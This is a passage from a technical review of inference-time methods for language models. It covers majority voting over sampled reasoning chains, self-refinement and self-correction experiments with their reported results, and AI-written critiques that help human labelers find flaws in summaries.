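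Cobbe and colleagues got further gains by combining ranking with voting. Results were best when the top three to five of 100 solutions voted on the final answer, or about the top 30 of 3,200. With voting, a wrong solution that the verifier ranks first is not chosen unless other high-scoring solutions share its answer. A later variant counts every sample's vote but weights it by the verifier's score. Fadeeva and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 25 samples. Weighted voting averaged 59.4 percent across five benchmarks, compared with 56.2 percent for plain voting. It took almost six times as much computation, mostly because the verifier was several times larger than the model that generated the samples.

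### Forty samples and a vote

Wang and colleagues, at Google, did no training. They reused the worked examples that Wei and colleagues had written for chain-of-thought prompting. To count the votes, a program extracted the number after "The answer is" in each of the 40 chains.

In one of their GSM8K examples, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The question asks for the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM overlooked the second stop and computed 60 − 20 = 40. One sampled chain computed 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. If 21 of the 40 samples answered 25, 12 overlooked the second stop and answered 40, and 7 overlooked the first and answered 45, the vote would return 25. Both correct methods would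 add to the count for 25, while the two oversights would split the wrong votes between 40 and 45.

On GSM8K as a whole, the vote raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. The table gives the results for all the models, with the last column showing the net share of errors that voting removed:

| Model | One greedy answer | Vote over 40 | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
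| UL2, 20 billion parameters | 4.1% | 7.3% | 3.2 | 3% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 17.1% | 27.7% | 10.6 | 13% |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-001 | 14.6% | 23.4% | 8.8 | 10% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 56.5% | 74.4% | 17.9 | 41% |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-002 | 60.1% | 78.0% | 17.9 | 45% |

Better models gained more from voting, as the theory predicts if a weak model's most common answer is seldom right. UL2 scored zero on joining the last letters of four words, with or without voting. But a strong model doesn't always gain much, even when it has many errors left to correct. PaLM rose only from 79.0 to 80.7 percent on a test of common sense, perhaps because its mistakes there were more consistent.

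The voting scores of 74.4 and 78.0 percent both beat the previous best published result, 55 percent, which came from the large GPT-3 model with a verifier. But the voting scores came from newer models, so the comparison does not show that voting is better than ranking. With voting, the older GPT-3 model in the table reached only 23.4 percent, less than the 35 percent that a GPT-3 model of the same nominal size had reached with fine-tuning alone.

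Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 samples. Most of the gain usually came from the first few samples, so they advised users to start with 5 or 10. Voting also raised accuracy on some tasks where a single chain of thought had lowered it. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 85.8 percent when it answered directly, 81.0 percent with one chain of thought and 88.4 percent with a vote over many chains.

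### Why the samples have to differ

Wang and colleagues tried using the model's own probabilities to choose an answer. Returning the sampled answer with the highest probability gained much less than voting did with the same number of samples. They also tried weighting each vote by the probability of its chain. PaLM scored 74.1 percent on GSM8K when the weight was the average probability per token, almost the same as with the plain vote, because the model gave nearly equal probabilities to right and wrong chains. The score was only 59.9 percent when they used the probability of the whole chain. A chain's total probability shrinks with every added token, so this weighting favors short chains, whether or not they are right.

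Beam search, an older method for finding probable text, keeps several of the most likely partial texts at each step and extends all of them. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of beams from one to ten on a set of algebra questions, UL2's accuracy fell from 23.6 to 16.1 percent, while sampling and voting raised it from 19.7 to 25.3 percent. These scores are close to the 20 percent expected from guessing among five options, so the comparison is weak evidence about difficult reasoning. On simpler arithmetic, voting over ten samples beat beam search by one point.

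The comparison with prompt ensembles is more informative. Wang and colleagues shuffled the worked examples in the prompt into 40 different orders, took LaMDA's greedy answer for each and held a vote. This scored 19.2 percent on GSM8K, compared with 27.7 for self-consistency with the same number of model runs and 17.1 for one run without voting. A new order changes a greedy answer only if it changes which token is most likely at some step, so many of the 40 runs probably made the same mistakes. Self-consistency uses sampling, which varies the reasoning itself. When the worked examples were bare equations, which leave less room for variety, voting over LaMDA's chains added only 1.5 points.

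### Agreement as a measure of confidence

Wang and colleagues also found that the larger the share of samples that agreed with the winning answer, the more often that answer was right. They suggested using low agreement as a sign of model uncertainty, which they had been unable to detect from token probabilities.

Agreement between samples still helps predict which answers are right when recent models answer difficult questions. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) sampled Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 eight times on each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions from GPQA. All eight samples agreed on 72 percent of the questions, and 91.5 percent of those answers were right, compared with about 62 percent of the answers to the other questions. A system could therefore give the unanimous answers and send the other questions to a person or a stronger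 model.

Twelve of the unanimous answers were wrong, which counting votes could not have revealed. Sedoc and colleagues also had a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, challenge the individual claims behind Sonnet's answers. It did not accept 8 of the 12, but it also did not accept 27 unanimous answers that were right. When all eight samples agreed and the challenger accepted the answer, accuracy was 96.3 percent. Challenging the claims and counting the votes evidently catch different mistakes, but the challenger was too strict to replace the vote.

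Agreement is much less useful when a model barely knows the subject. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) took 64 samples per GPQA Diamond question from two small models without reasoning training. On the questions with the highest agreement, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B was right only 52.5 percent of the time. Llama-3-8B was right 28.6 percent of the time, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing and below its own result on questions with low agreement. Models can also agree for reasons unrelated to the subject. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) cites an experiment by Ding in which reordering the answer options cut the accuracy of majority votes from 50 to 29 percent, so part of the agreement had depended on the options' positions.

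In Bahuguna's experiment, voting raised Qwen's average accuracy from 34.2 to 36.9 percent but lowered its accuracy on 56.6 percent of the questions. The right answer was not the most common one on most questions, but large gains on a smaller number of questions outweighed the losses. To choose which questions to vote on, Bahuguna then accepted the leading answer if at least three quarters of eight samples shared it, and otherwise took all 64 samples. Accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of always voting, with about 37 percent fewer samples.

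Saving computation may be the more dependable use of agreement among sampled answers. Adaptive-Consistency (Aggarwal et al., 2023) stops sampling once the answers converge. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) reports that the method needed up to 7.9 times fewer samples and lost less than 0.1 percent in accuracy.

### Answers that a program cannot match

Wang and colleagues noted that voting could extend from fixed answers to free text, given a good way to judge whether two texts agree or contradict each other. Suppose three of five draft replies to a customer give Tuesday as the day a parcel will arrive, and two give Thursday. A reader can see that Tuesday has the majority, but all five replies are worded differently, so counting exact matches gives each of them one vote.

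Later methods hand that judgement to a language model. In Universal Self-Consistency, as Sedoc and colleagues describe it, a model reads all the samples and selects the one most consistent with the others. This requires one extra call, with a long prompt. Unlike a vote count, the model can also misjudge which sample is most consistent. On GPQA Diamond, where votes can be counted, the model's selections were right 81.8 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent for a vote count. That small difference is weak evidence of how well the method works on essays or emails, where votes can't be counted and there is often no single right answer.

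Loo also used a model to choose among samples, on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained only 0.4 points from 20 samples, equivalent to one of the test's 250 questions, and its accuracy rose and fell irregularly as the number of samples increased.

Semantic entropy is another approach that uses agreement between samples. It groups free-text answers by meaning and measures how widely the samples spread across the groups. A wide spread suggests error. Like voting, the method can miss an error that all the samples share. In an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2025) that Althoubi cites, semantic entropy scored 0.88 at separating right answers from wrong ones when the wrong samples varied, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.46 when every sample made the same mistake.

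### Voting on top of reasoning models

Voting has fewer mistakes to correct in reasoning models, because they already check and revise within a single chain. Their remaining mistakes are also more alike. Althoubi measured this with Qwen3 models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, which have a reasoning mode that users can switch off without changing any parameters. Two wrong answers to the same question matched more often with reasoning on, at both sizes and on all five benchmarks. On MATH-500, the rate for the larger model was 49 percent with reasoning and 30 percent without. Reasoning models also fail on fewer and probably harder questions, which could have produced the difference, so Althoubi repeated the comparison using only questions that both modes had missed at least twice. The difference remained in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

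Repeated mistakes make voting less effective, but reasoning hardly changed the overall value of voting. Reasoning also cut the average share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37 to 14 percent. On MATH-500, taking eight votes instead of one added 1.1 points for four reasoning models and 3.5 points for four others, which removed about a quarter of the errors in each group.

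Harder tests leave more room. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, compared single chains with votes over 512 chains from open reasoning models, using two mathematics competitions for strong secondary-school students, AIME and HMMT, as well as GPQA Diamond:

| Model | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 76.9% → 82.3% | 58.1% → 69.6% | 62.8% → 72.5% |
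| Qwen3-32B | 71.7% → 80.1% | 51.9% → 63.3% | 68.9% → 72.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.8% → 97.0% | 78.9% → 92.9% | not listed |

These gains are about as large as many that Wang and colleagues reported in 2022, but they required far more tokens because each chain is long. Raising Qwen3-8B from 68 to 82 percent on AIME 2025 took 511 extra chains per question and 100 million extra tokens.

Loo argues that drawing many samples per question has become hard to justify. On MATH-500, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98 percent with one sample, 99.2 percent with three and 99.6 percent with fifteen. Loo stresses that using fifteen times the tokens raised the score by only 1.6 points. However, that gain eliminated four fifths of the errors, most of them with only three samples. Whether the extra samples are worthwhile depends on how serious an error would be. Loo's case is strongest for easy questions, where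 nearly all the extra samples repeat an answer that was already right.

Researchers have also tried to improve voting by using the model's confidence in its own tokens. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark with eight samples each, and none beat plain voting by a statistically significant margin. Weighted and plain votes gave the same result 98.5 percent of the time. Fu and colleagues likewise found that weighting 512 votes by average confidence changed almost nothing. They did better when they let only the tenth of chains with the most confident endings vote. DeepSeek-8B then rose from 69.6 to 83.9 percent on HMMT, and GPT-OSS-120B rose from 97.0 to 99.9 percent on AIME. But GPT-OSS-120B fell from 92.9 to 88.9 percent on HMMT, so filtering can lower accuracy when a model's most confident chains share a mistake. HMMT has only 30 problems, so a change of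 four points is little more than one problem.

The benefit of separate attempts also depends on the kind of task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 for the UK's AI Security Institute. Dividing a token budget among parallel attempts helped most on medical and expert-knowledge questions and least on tasks where a model works with tools in a persistent environment, such as repairing software. They did not test voting, which for software repair would need a way to match one repaired program with another.

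*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) examined the errors that remain after a vote, using 150 competition problems from 2025 and 2026 and three open reasoning models. A vote over 16 samples was right 78.4 percent of the time, and the right answer appeared somewhere among the samples 87.7 percent of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was usually missing from the samples, so even a perfect verifier could have corrected only 43 percent of the failures. Going from 8 samples to 16 didn't reliably help either. It raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points for one model and 0.2 for another, and lowered it slightly for the third.

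Checking the vote with programs worked better. Ma and Zhang had each model write eight programs to compute the answer and replaced the original vote if at least six programs agreed on a different answer. This added 2.6 points and never replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Eight more chains of ordinary reasoning under the same rule added less than 0.2 points. Letting a stronger model overrule a weaker one's vote usually improved on the weaker model but never clearly beat a vote by the stronger model alone.

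## Experiments on models that revise their own answers

The first experiments on revision reported large gains. In later experiments on questions with one right answer, the gains often vanished unless the model received outside feedback about when it was wrong.

### The Self-Refine loop

Madaan and colleagues designed a loop in which a model writes an answer, gives feedback on it and rewrites it. The loop returns the last answer after a set number of rounds, or earlier if the feedback contains a stop signal, such as a high enough score. In one example, the first answer is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. In its feedback, the model describes this method as slow and suggests the formula N(N + 1)/2, which it then uses in the rewritten program.

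They tested three OpenAI models on seven tasks. The table gives the scores of two of the models before and after refinement:

| Task | What the score measures | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | preference | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Replying in a conversation | preference | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Making a program faster | programs improved | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
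| Making a program readable | variables with suitable names | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Solving GSM8K problems | problems solved | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |
| Inventing an acronym | preference | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Writing a text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts | concepts included | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |

The average gain was about 20 points, but points measure different things in different rows. In the conversation task, each model's two scores are the shares of comparisons that its original and revised replies won, so they add up to 100. GPT-4's gain of 49 points therefore means that judges preferred the revised reply about three times out of four.

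Mathematics was the exception. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94 percent of its solutions, although a quarter of them were wrong, so it must have approved at least three quarters of the wrong ones. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain from revision rose to more than 5 points.

Madaan and colleagues also varied the feedback. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero when it rewrote without any. Differences were smaller on the other two tasks. They then examined 35 programming and mathematics cases in which refinement had failed. In 61 percent the feedback suggested an unsuitable fix, in 33 percent it put the error in the wrong place, and in the remaining 6 percent the model applied good feedback badly. At least on these two tasks, then, refinement failed mostly because the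 model misjudged where the fault was or how to fix it.

### Revision with and without an oracle

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether models could revise their reasoning without outside help. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, an oracle ended the process as soon as an answer was right. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. Besides GSM8K, they used CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

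| Model and test | First answer | With an oracle | One round without | Two rounds without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

GPT-4 answered only 200 GSM8K questions, so its fall from 95.5 to 89.0 percent means 13 fewer correct answers. But GPT-4-Turbo and Meta's Llama-2 also lost accuracy on both tests they were given, and Llama-2 fell from 62.0 to 36.5 percent on GSM8K.

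An oracle can produce a large gain even if the model fixes nothing by reasoning. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. If a program guessed at random among the other four whenever GPT-3.5's answer was wrong, two different guesses would correct half the errors and raise accuracy from 75.8 to about 88 percent, close to the 89.7 percent that GPT-3.5 reached with the oracle.

Two GSM8K problems show that reviewing an answer can help or mislead a model. In the first, Christina invites 16 people to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them will not come. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, which counted the absences twice and gave 9 bags. On review, it identified the error and changed the answer to 12. In the second, Terry eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, and the question asks what he spends in 30 days. The model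 correctly answered $75, but on review it reported an error that did not exist.

GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than corrected a wrong one. GPT-4 changed its answers less often, but it began with about 21 right answers for every wrong one, so by the revision formula, changing even a small share of the right answers to wrong ones was enough to lower its accuracy.

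### Three objections to the earlier gains

Huang and colleagues traced some of the improvements reported in earlier studies to oracles, which use the correct answer to judge the model's attempts. In Reflexion, a method that Shinn and colleagues published in 2023, a model that fails at a task writes a reflection on what went wrong, keeps it in memory and tries again. The HotpotQA experiments used the correct answer to determine whether the model had failed. RCI, a method from Kim and colleagues, used correct answers in the same way on GSM8K and CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues' objection is that someone who already has the correct answer has little need of the model. It does not apply when the task itself provides feedback, as when a program fails its tests and the error messages help the model to fix it.

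Other studies had compared methods that used different numbers of responses. In multi-agent debate, which Du and colleagues proposed in 2023, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Du and colleagues compared three debating copies with a vote over three samples, although the debate produced more responses than that. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 on all of GSM8K's test problems:

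| Responses | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

A single answer scored 76.7 percent, so debate helped, but voting helped more for the same number of responses. Huang and colleagues suggest that debate is itself a kind of vote, in which the copies of the model converge on an answer instead of a program counting their answers. If so, reading the other answers may do harm by making later responses less independent.

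The last objection concerns weak first prompts. Madaan and colleagues asked models to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but did not make clear in the first prompt that the text had to include all of them. In the feedback prompt, they did ask which concepts were missing. When Huang and colleagues added a sentence to the first prompt requiring every concept, ChatGPT's first attempt scored 81.8, well above the 67.0 that Madaan and colleagues had reported after refinement. Refining this first attempt lowered the score to 75.1.

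This also weakens another result from Madaan and colleagues. People preferred one refined output to all four unrefined samples, which seemed to show that refinement does more than provide extra attempts. But all four samples came from the first prompt, so they lacked whatever the feedback prompt had added.

### Testing the checker, the critic and the reviser separately

A self-correcting model has to judge whether an answer is right, identify what is wrong with it and use that criticism to improve it. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested these abilities separately in GPT-4, using puzzles whose solutions a simple program can check without error.

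The Game of 24 asks for an arithmetic expression that combines four numbers to make 24. Graph colouring asks for a colour for each point in a network so that connected points differ. Blocksworld asks for a series of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld disguises the same puzzles by renaming the actions and objects. The table shows the percentage solved out of 100 instances of each, with up to 15 rounds or attempts:

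| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 checks and criticises its answers | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Program says only "right" or "wrong" | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Program also names the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Program checks fresh attempts, no feedback | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Vote | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

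When checking graph colourings, GPT-4 rejected 96 percent of the correct ones. If a correct answer is rejected in best-of-N sampling, the remaining samples may include another. In a revision loop, the rejection also adds a false criticism to the next prompt, and in graph colouring GPT-4 usually ran out of rounds with a worse answer. In Blocksworld, the only puzzle where self-critique helped, it accepted 85 percent of correct plans and 19 percent of wrong ones.

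The model's written criticism was also unreliable. In graph colouring, it cited connections that did not exist. In the Game of 24, Stechly and colleagues gave it expressions that all equalled 24. It calculated 24 for 81.6 percent of them but accepted only 79.1 percent, so it sometimes calculated the value correctly and still rejected the expression.

To test how well GPT-4 used criticism, Stechly and colleagues had the program write the criticism. On three of the puzzles, detailed feedback helped no more than just telling GPT-4 that its answer was wrong, and asking the original question again worked about as well as either. With 25 fresh attempts instead of 15, GPT-4 solved 42 percent of the Game of 24 puzzles. Fresh attempts also use less computation than revisions. They conclude that most of the gain comes from having enough guesses and a sound checker.

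That conclusion is too strong for Blocksworld, where telling GPT-4 the first error in its plan raised the score from 60 to 87 percent, while 25 fresh attempts reached only 72 percent. GPT-4 could use accurate criticism of a plan, even though it could not reliably write such criticism itself.

### Replies from the defenders of self-correction

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, blamed the wording of Huang and colleagues' prompts, because an instruction to "find problems" suggests that there are some. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 correctly says that a snake in tall grass is likely to be in a field. When told to find problems, it says that snakes also live in forests and changes its answer to "tropical forest". When asked neutrally to verify whether the response is the most appropriate one, it keeps its answer.

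They also recommended temperature 0, because random sampling can change whether the model judges its answer to be correct. GPT-3.5 was sensitive to this because it usually gave its judgment before its reasons. Temperature made little difference for GPT-4, which gave its reasons first.

With neutral prompts and temperature 0, average accuracy over the benchmarks rose for all four main models, by 1.1 points for GPT-3.5, 0.6 for GPT-4, 0.9 for Mistral 7B and 1.0 for Llama 3.1 8B. With Huang and colleagues' wording at the same temperature, GPT-4 lost 8.6 points and Llama lost 11.7. The wording therefore explains much more of the dispute than the temperature does. But a gain of about one point is small for three model calls, given that a vote over three samples added almost 6 points on GSM8K in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

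Some apparent corrections may not involve any change in reasoning. If a model solves a problem but writes the answer in a form that the grading program cannot read, a second pass can raise its score just by reformatting the answer. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates changes in content from changes in format. It finds that format accounts for most of the apparent effect of self-correction in models of up to 12 billion parameters, and its provisional results for a much larger model suggest the same. Formatting may also explain one of Liu and colleagues' results. On GSM8K, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model with 14 billion parameters rose from 74.5 to 88.6 percent after revision, but the 3-billion-parameter version had scored 85.2 percent on its first try, and a larger model in the same family is unlikely to be that much worse at arithmetic.

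Google DeepMind published a stronger reply, on planning. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a procedure for checking its plans. For each action, the model had to look up the required conditions, check that they held and write down the resulting state. If it judged the plan wrong, it tried again with the failed plan and the critique in the prompt, up to ten times. Accuracy on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks rose from 49.8 to 85.5 percent. When each verdict was decided by a majority of five critiques, accuracy reached 89.3 percent, close to the 91.5 percent achieved with an oracle.

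Most of the gain depended on the instructions in the critique prompt. On a harder set with up to seven blocks, the full prompt raised accuracy from about 56 to 79.5 percent. Accuracy was 64.0 percent without the three-step instructions and 57.5 percent without the instruction to verify each action. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o also gained more than 20 points on the smaller problems, but the weaker Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld.

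So models can correct plans without outside feedback when they know exactly how to check them. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from criticism. The planning prompt gave examples of finished plans and did not use chain of thought, so the critique may have been the first time the model worked through the moves. In a fairer baseline, the model would track each state while writing the first plan. Bohnet and colleagues also compared a single plan with a loop that made about six calls per problem, or fourteen with voting.

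Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, tested whether models correct errors within a single answer. They let a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, had another model plant an error in it, and had the first model continue as if it had written the error itself. In one problem, Eliza earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, but the planted error changes this to 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B calculated an overtime rate of $15, then identified the conflict with the question and corrected the rate to $12.

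Most models usually failed to recover from the planted errors. On GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.4 percent without planted errors to 43.1 percent with them, and Cohere's Command R7B fell from 88.0 to 10.8. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell only from 96.4 to 89.3. Models without reasoning training evidently have some ability to notice errors, and training can strengthen it. But Silver and colleagues warn that planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own. Every altered solution contained an error, so the experiment could not measure how often the same tendency to doubt leads models to replace correct answers with wrong ones, which had lowered the scores in Huang and colleagues' tests.

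### Tasks of taste and tasks with one right answer

Madaan and colleagues found that self-revision brought large gains in conversation and almost none in mathematics. One reason is that conversation allows many acceptable replies, so a needless change does less damage there than in mathematics, where almost any change to a correct answer makes it wrong. Huang and colleagues add that models are better at judging whether a response is inappropriate than at finding errors in their own reasoning.

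Failed revisions are also harder to identify when quality is a matter of taste. Kambhampati (2024) points out in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that no program can reliably check an essay, so people can easily mistake a model for a competent critic. Blind comparisons like those of Madaan and colleagues partly address this problem by measuring which version readers prefer.

Another possible reason is that the feedback prompts described what the judges wanted. For conversations, for example, the feedback covered how engaging a reply was and how well it showed an understanding of the user. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this. Its benchmark has 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including essays and law exam questions. Each problem comes with a checklist of about ten criteria, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed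 on 29.5 percent of the problems at first and 31.3 percent after four chances to revise. When the researchers showed it the checklist before it revised, it passed on 75.8 percent.

Self-refinement therefore does not automatically improve answers to open-ended tasks. Gemini could make most of the necessary changes but could not identify which ones were needed. The comparison somewhat exaggerates this gap, because Lee and colleagues wrote many of the checklists from model answers, so a criterion could reveal part of the solution as well as the standard for judging it.

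### Newer models under the same test

Lee and colleagues tested 34 models and found that none gained more than 2.6 points from unguided revision. GPT-5 rose from 27.5 to 29.1 percent and Claude Opus 4.1 from 18.7 to 20.8, while GPT-4.1 fell from 23.4 to 21.8. The strict scoring hides partial improvements, since an answer that goes from meeting six criteria to meeting nine still fails. Some gains were larger in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 improved by 7.8 points.

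Reasoning models did slightly better than others on average, but DeepSeek-R1 fell from 8.1 to 7.9 percent. It used 70 percent fewer reasoning tokens after the first answer. It had often questioned its steps and tried alternatives while writing that answer, but in later rounds it mostly checked that the existing answer was consistent and approved it. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that a separate round of self-verification adds little to models that already check themselves while solving a problem.

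In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found more consistent gains by choosing tasks on which revision seemed likely to work. Their clearest case is SAT, a puzzle in which the solver must find true or false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. A model can check its solution by substituting the values into the conditions. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 93.6 percent and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97 to 100, and no model changed right answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1 percent of the puzzles.

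Gains were smaller where checking was harder. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected wrong answers on 10.6 percent of the questions and changed right answers to wrong ones on 9.3 percent, a net gain of about one percentage point. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99 percent of turns, and its score fell. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with voting or with longer first attempts, so the extra computation could explain part of the gains.

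In the largest of the recent tests, Zhang (2026), *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, revise their answers on up to three benchmarks. Accuracy fell for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. It fell for 10 of 28 on GSM8K and for 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations.

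Some of the biggest gains started from surprisingly low scores. Revision raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 17.4 to 43.0 percent on GSM8K, where Silver and colleagues had measured 88 percent for the similarly sized Command R7B. Unreadable or unfinished first answers probably explain part of that rise. Revision also turned 19 percent of Llama's correct first answers into wrong ones.

Zhang also tested Liu and colleagues' point about wording by giving 11 models five different instructions for revising the same BoolQ answers. The neutral instruction did the least harm, as Liu and colleagues would predict, but average accuracy fell with all five.

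A system can avoid some of this harm by revising only the answers that seem likely to benefit. Zhang trained small programs to choose those answers using signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 percent, while selective revision raised it to 86.0. But for a Qwen3 coding model on Corr2Cause, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1 to 83.7 percent, and the selective system gained nothing. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the records do not show that the final test was fully separate from the data used to tune the selection.

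## Experiments on AI-written critiques and critic models for human raters

A false criticism does less harm when a person can reject it than when it goes straight back to the model. OpenAI researchers tested critiques on human readers in 2022 and 2024. In both projects they also sampled many critiques and used a model to select the best, so their work on human oversight produced early results about inference-time compute.

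### One model that answers, judges and criticises

Saunders and colleagues had models summarize one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. In one story, a quiet king who does all the work himself is revealed at the end to be Minecraft Steve, a video game character. The first summary gave the setting as a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the story is set in a video game, and the rewritten summary added this.

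The same model found, described and repaired flaws in summaries. It also learned from human examples to judge whether a critique is valid and helpful, and to rewrite an answer without being given a critique.

The researchers collected the data in rounds, because labelers needed a model's summaries before they could criticise them, and its critiques before they could judge those. The largest set contained about 42,000 judgements of critiques, compared with about 6,000 summaries. Because the model was trained on all the data together, it had the same knowledge when writing summaries as when critiquing them, and should have been able to recognise the same mistakes in both roles.

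The researchers treated whether an answer has a flaw and whether a critique is helpful as yes-or-no questions, and turned the probabilities of "yes" and "no" into a flaw score and a helpfulness score. A program can use these scores to choose among many samples without asking a person.

### Six conditions for human labelers

To test whether critiques help people find flaws, Saunders and colleagues used three summaries for each question. The model wrote one, and the same person wrote the other two, one honestly and one with a deliberately hidden flaw. One labeler looked for flaws in each summary unaided, and another did so with up to eight of the model's critiques, making six conditions. The critiques were sorted by helpfulness score, and labelers could adopt or edit them. The passages were long, and the researchers told labelers to read only as much as they needed.

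Labelers found about 50 percent more flaws when they had AI-written critiques to help them. They found something to criticise in 78 percent of the model's summaries, compared with 54 percent without help, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. They edited only 15 percent of the critiques they adopted.

The hidden flaws provide a check on whether these figures simply reflect labelers accepting whatever a model suggests, because the person who planted each flaw knew what it was. Labelers found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time with help and 27 percent without. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the difference is about two and a half times its own standard error. Help therefore led labelers to more real flaws, and the share of their critiques that the people who planted the flaws judged valid was almost the same, at 71 percent with help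 and 73 percent without.

An earlier trial varied the number of critiques shown to labelers. They found an average of 0.74 flaws per summary with no critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes in all three cases. The second four critiques thus helped nearly as much as the first four. This is a small example of using inference-time compute to improve oversight, although it does not show where the benefit would stop.

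### When the model reads its own critiques

Saunders and colleagues also had the model use critiques to revise its summaries. The model wrote a summary, sampled several critiques, and used the one with the highest helpfulness score to rewrite the summary. It then compared the flaw scores of the two versions so that it could keep the original if the rewrite was no better.

The largest models improved their summaries by critiquing and rewriting them, while the smallest gained little or nothing. When the model chose the best of several critiques, its rewrites were clearly better than those made without any critique, but with one unselected critique they were not clearly better.

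Sampling and scoring eight critiques takes roughly as much computation as sampling and scoring eight new summaries. The best of eight new summaries was about as good as the rewrite based on the best critique. Rewriting the original summary eight times without a critique, and keeping the version with the best flaw score, was possibly better than both. The results were noisy, but they gave no reason to think critiques were a better use of computation than plain resampling. They did show that a model could use extra computation to produce better summaries with no person involved.

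Larger models also wrote more helpful critiques of their own work, even though their summaries had fewer obvious faults to find. The share of summaries in which labelers could find no flaw rose from less than 15 percent for the weakest model to more than 30 percent for the strongest. Even among summaries with known flaws, the stronger models' critiques of their own summaries were helpful more often.

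### Flaws a model detects but does not explain

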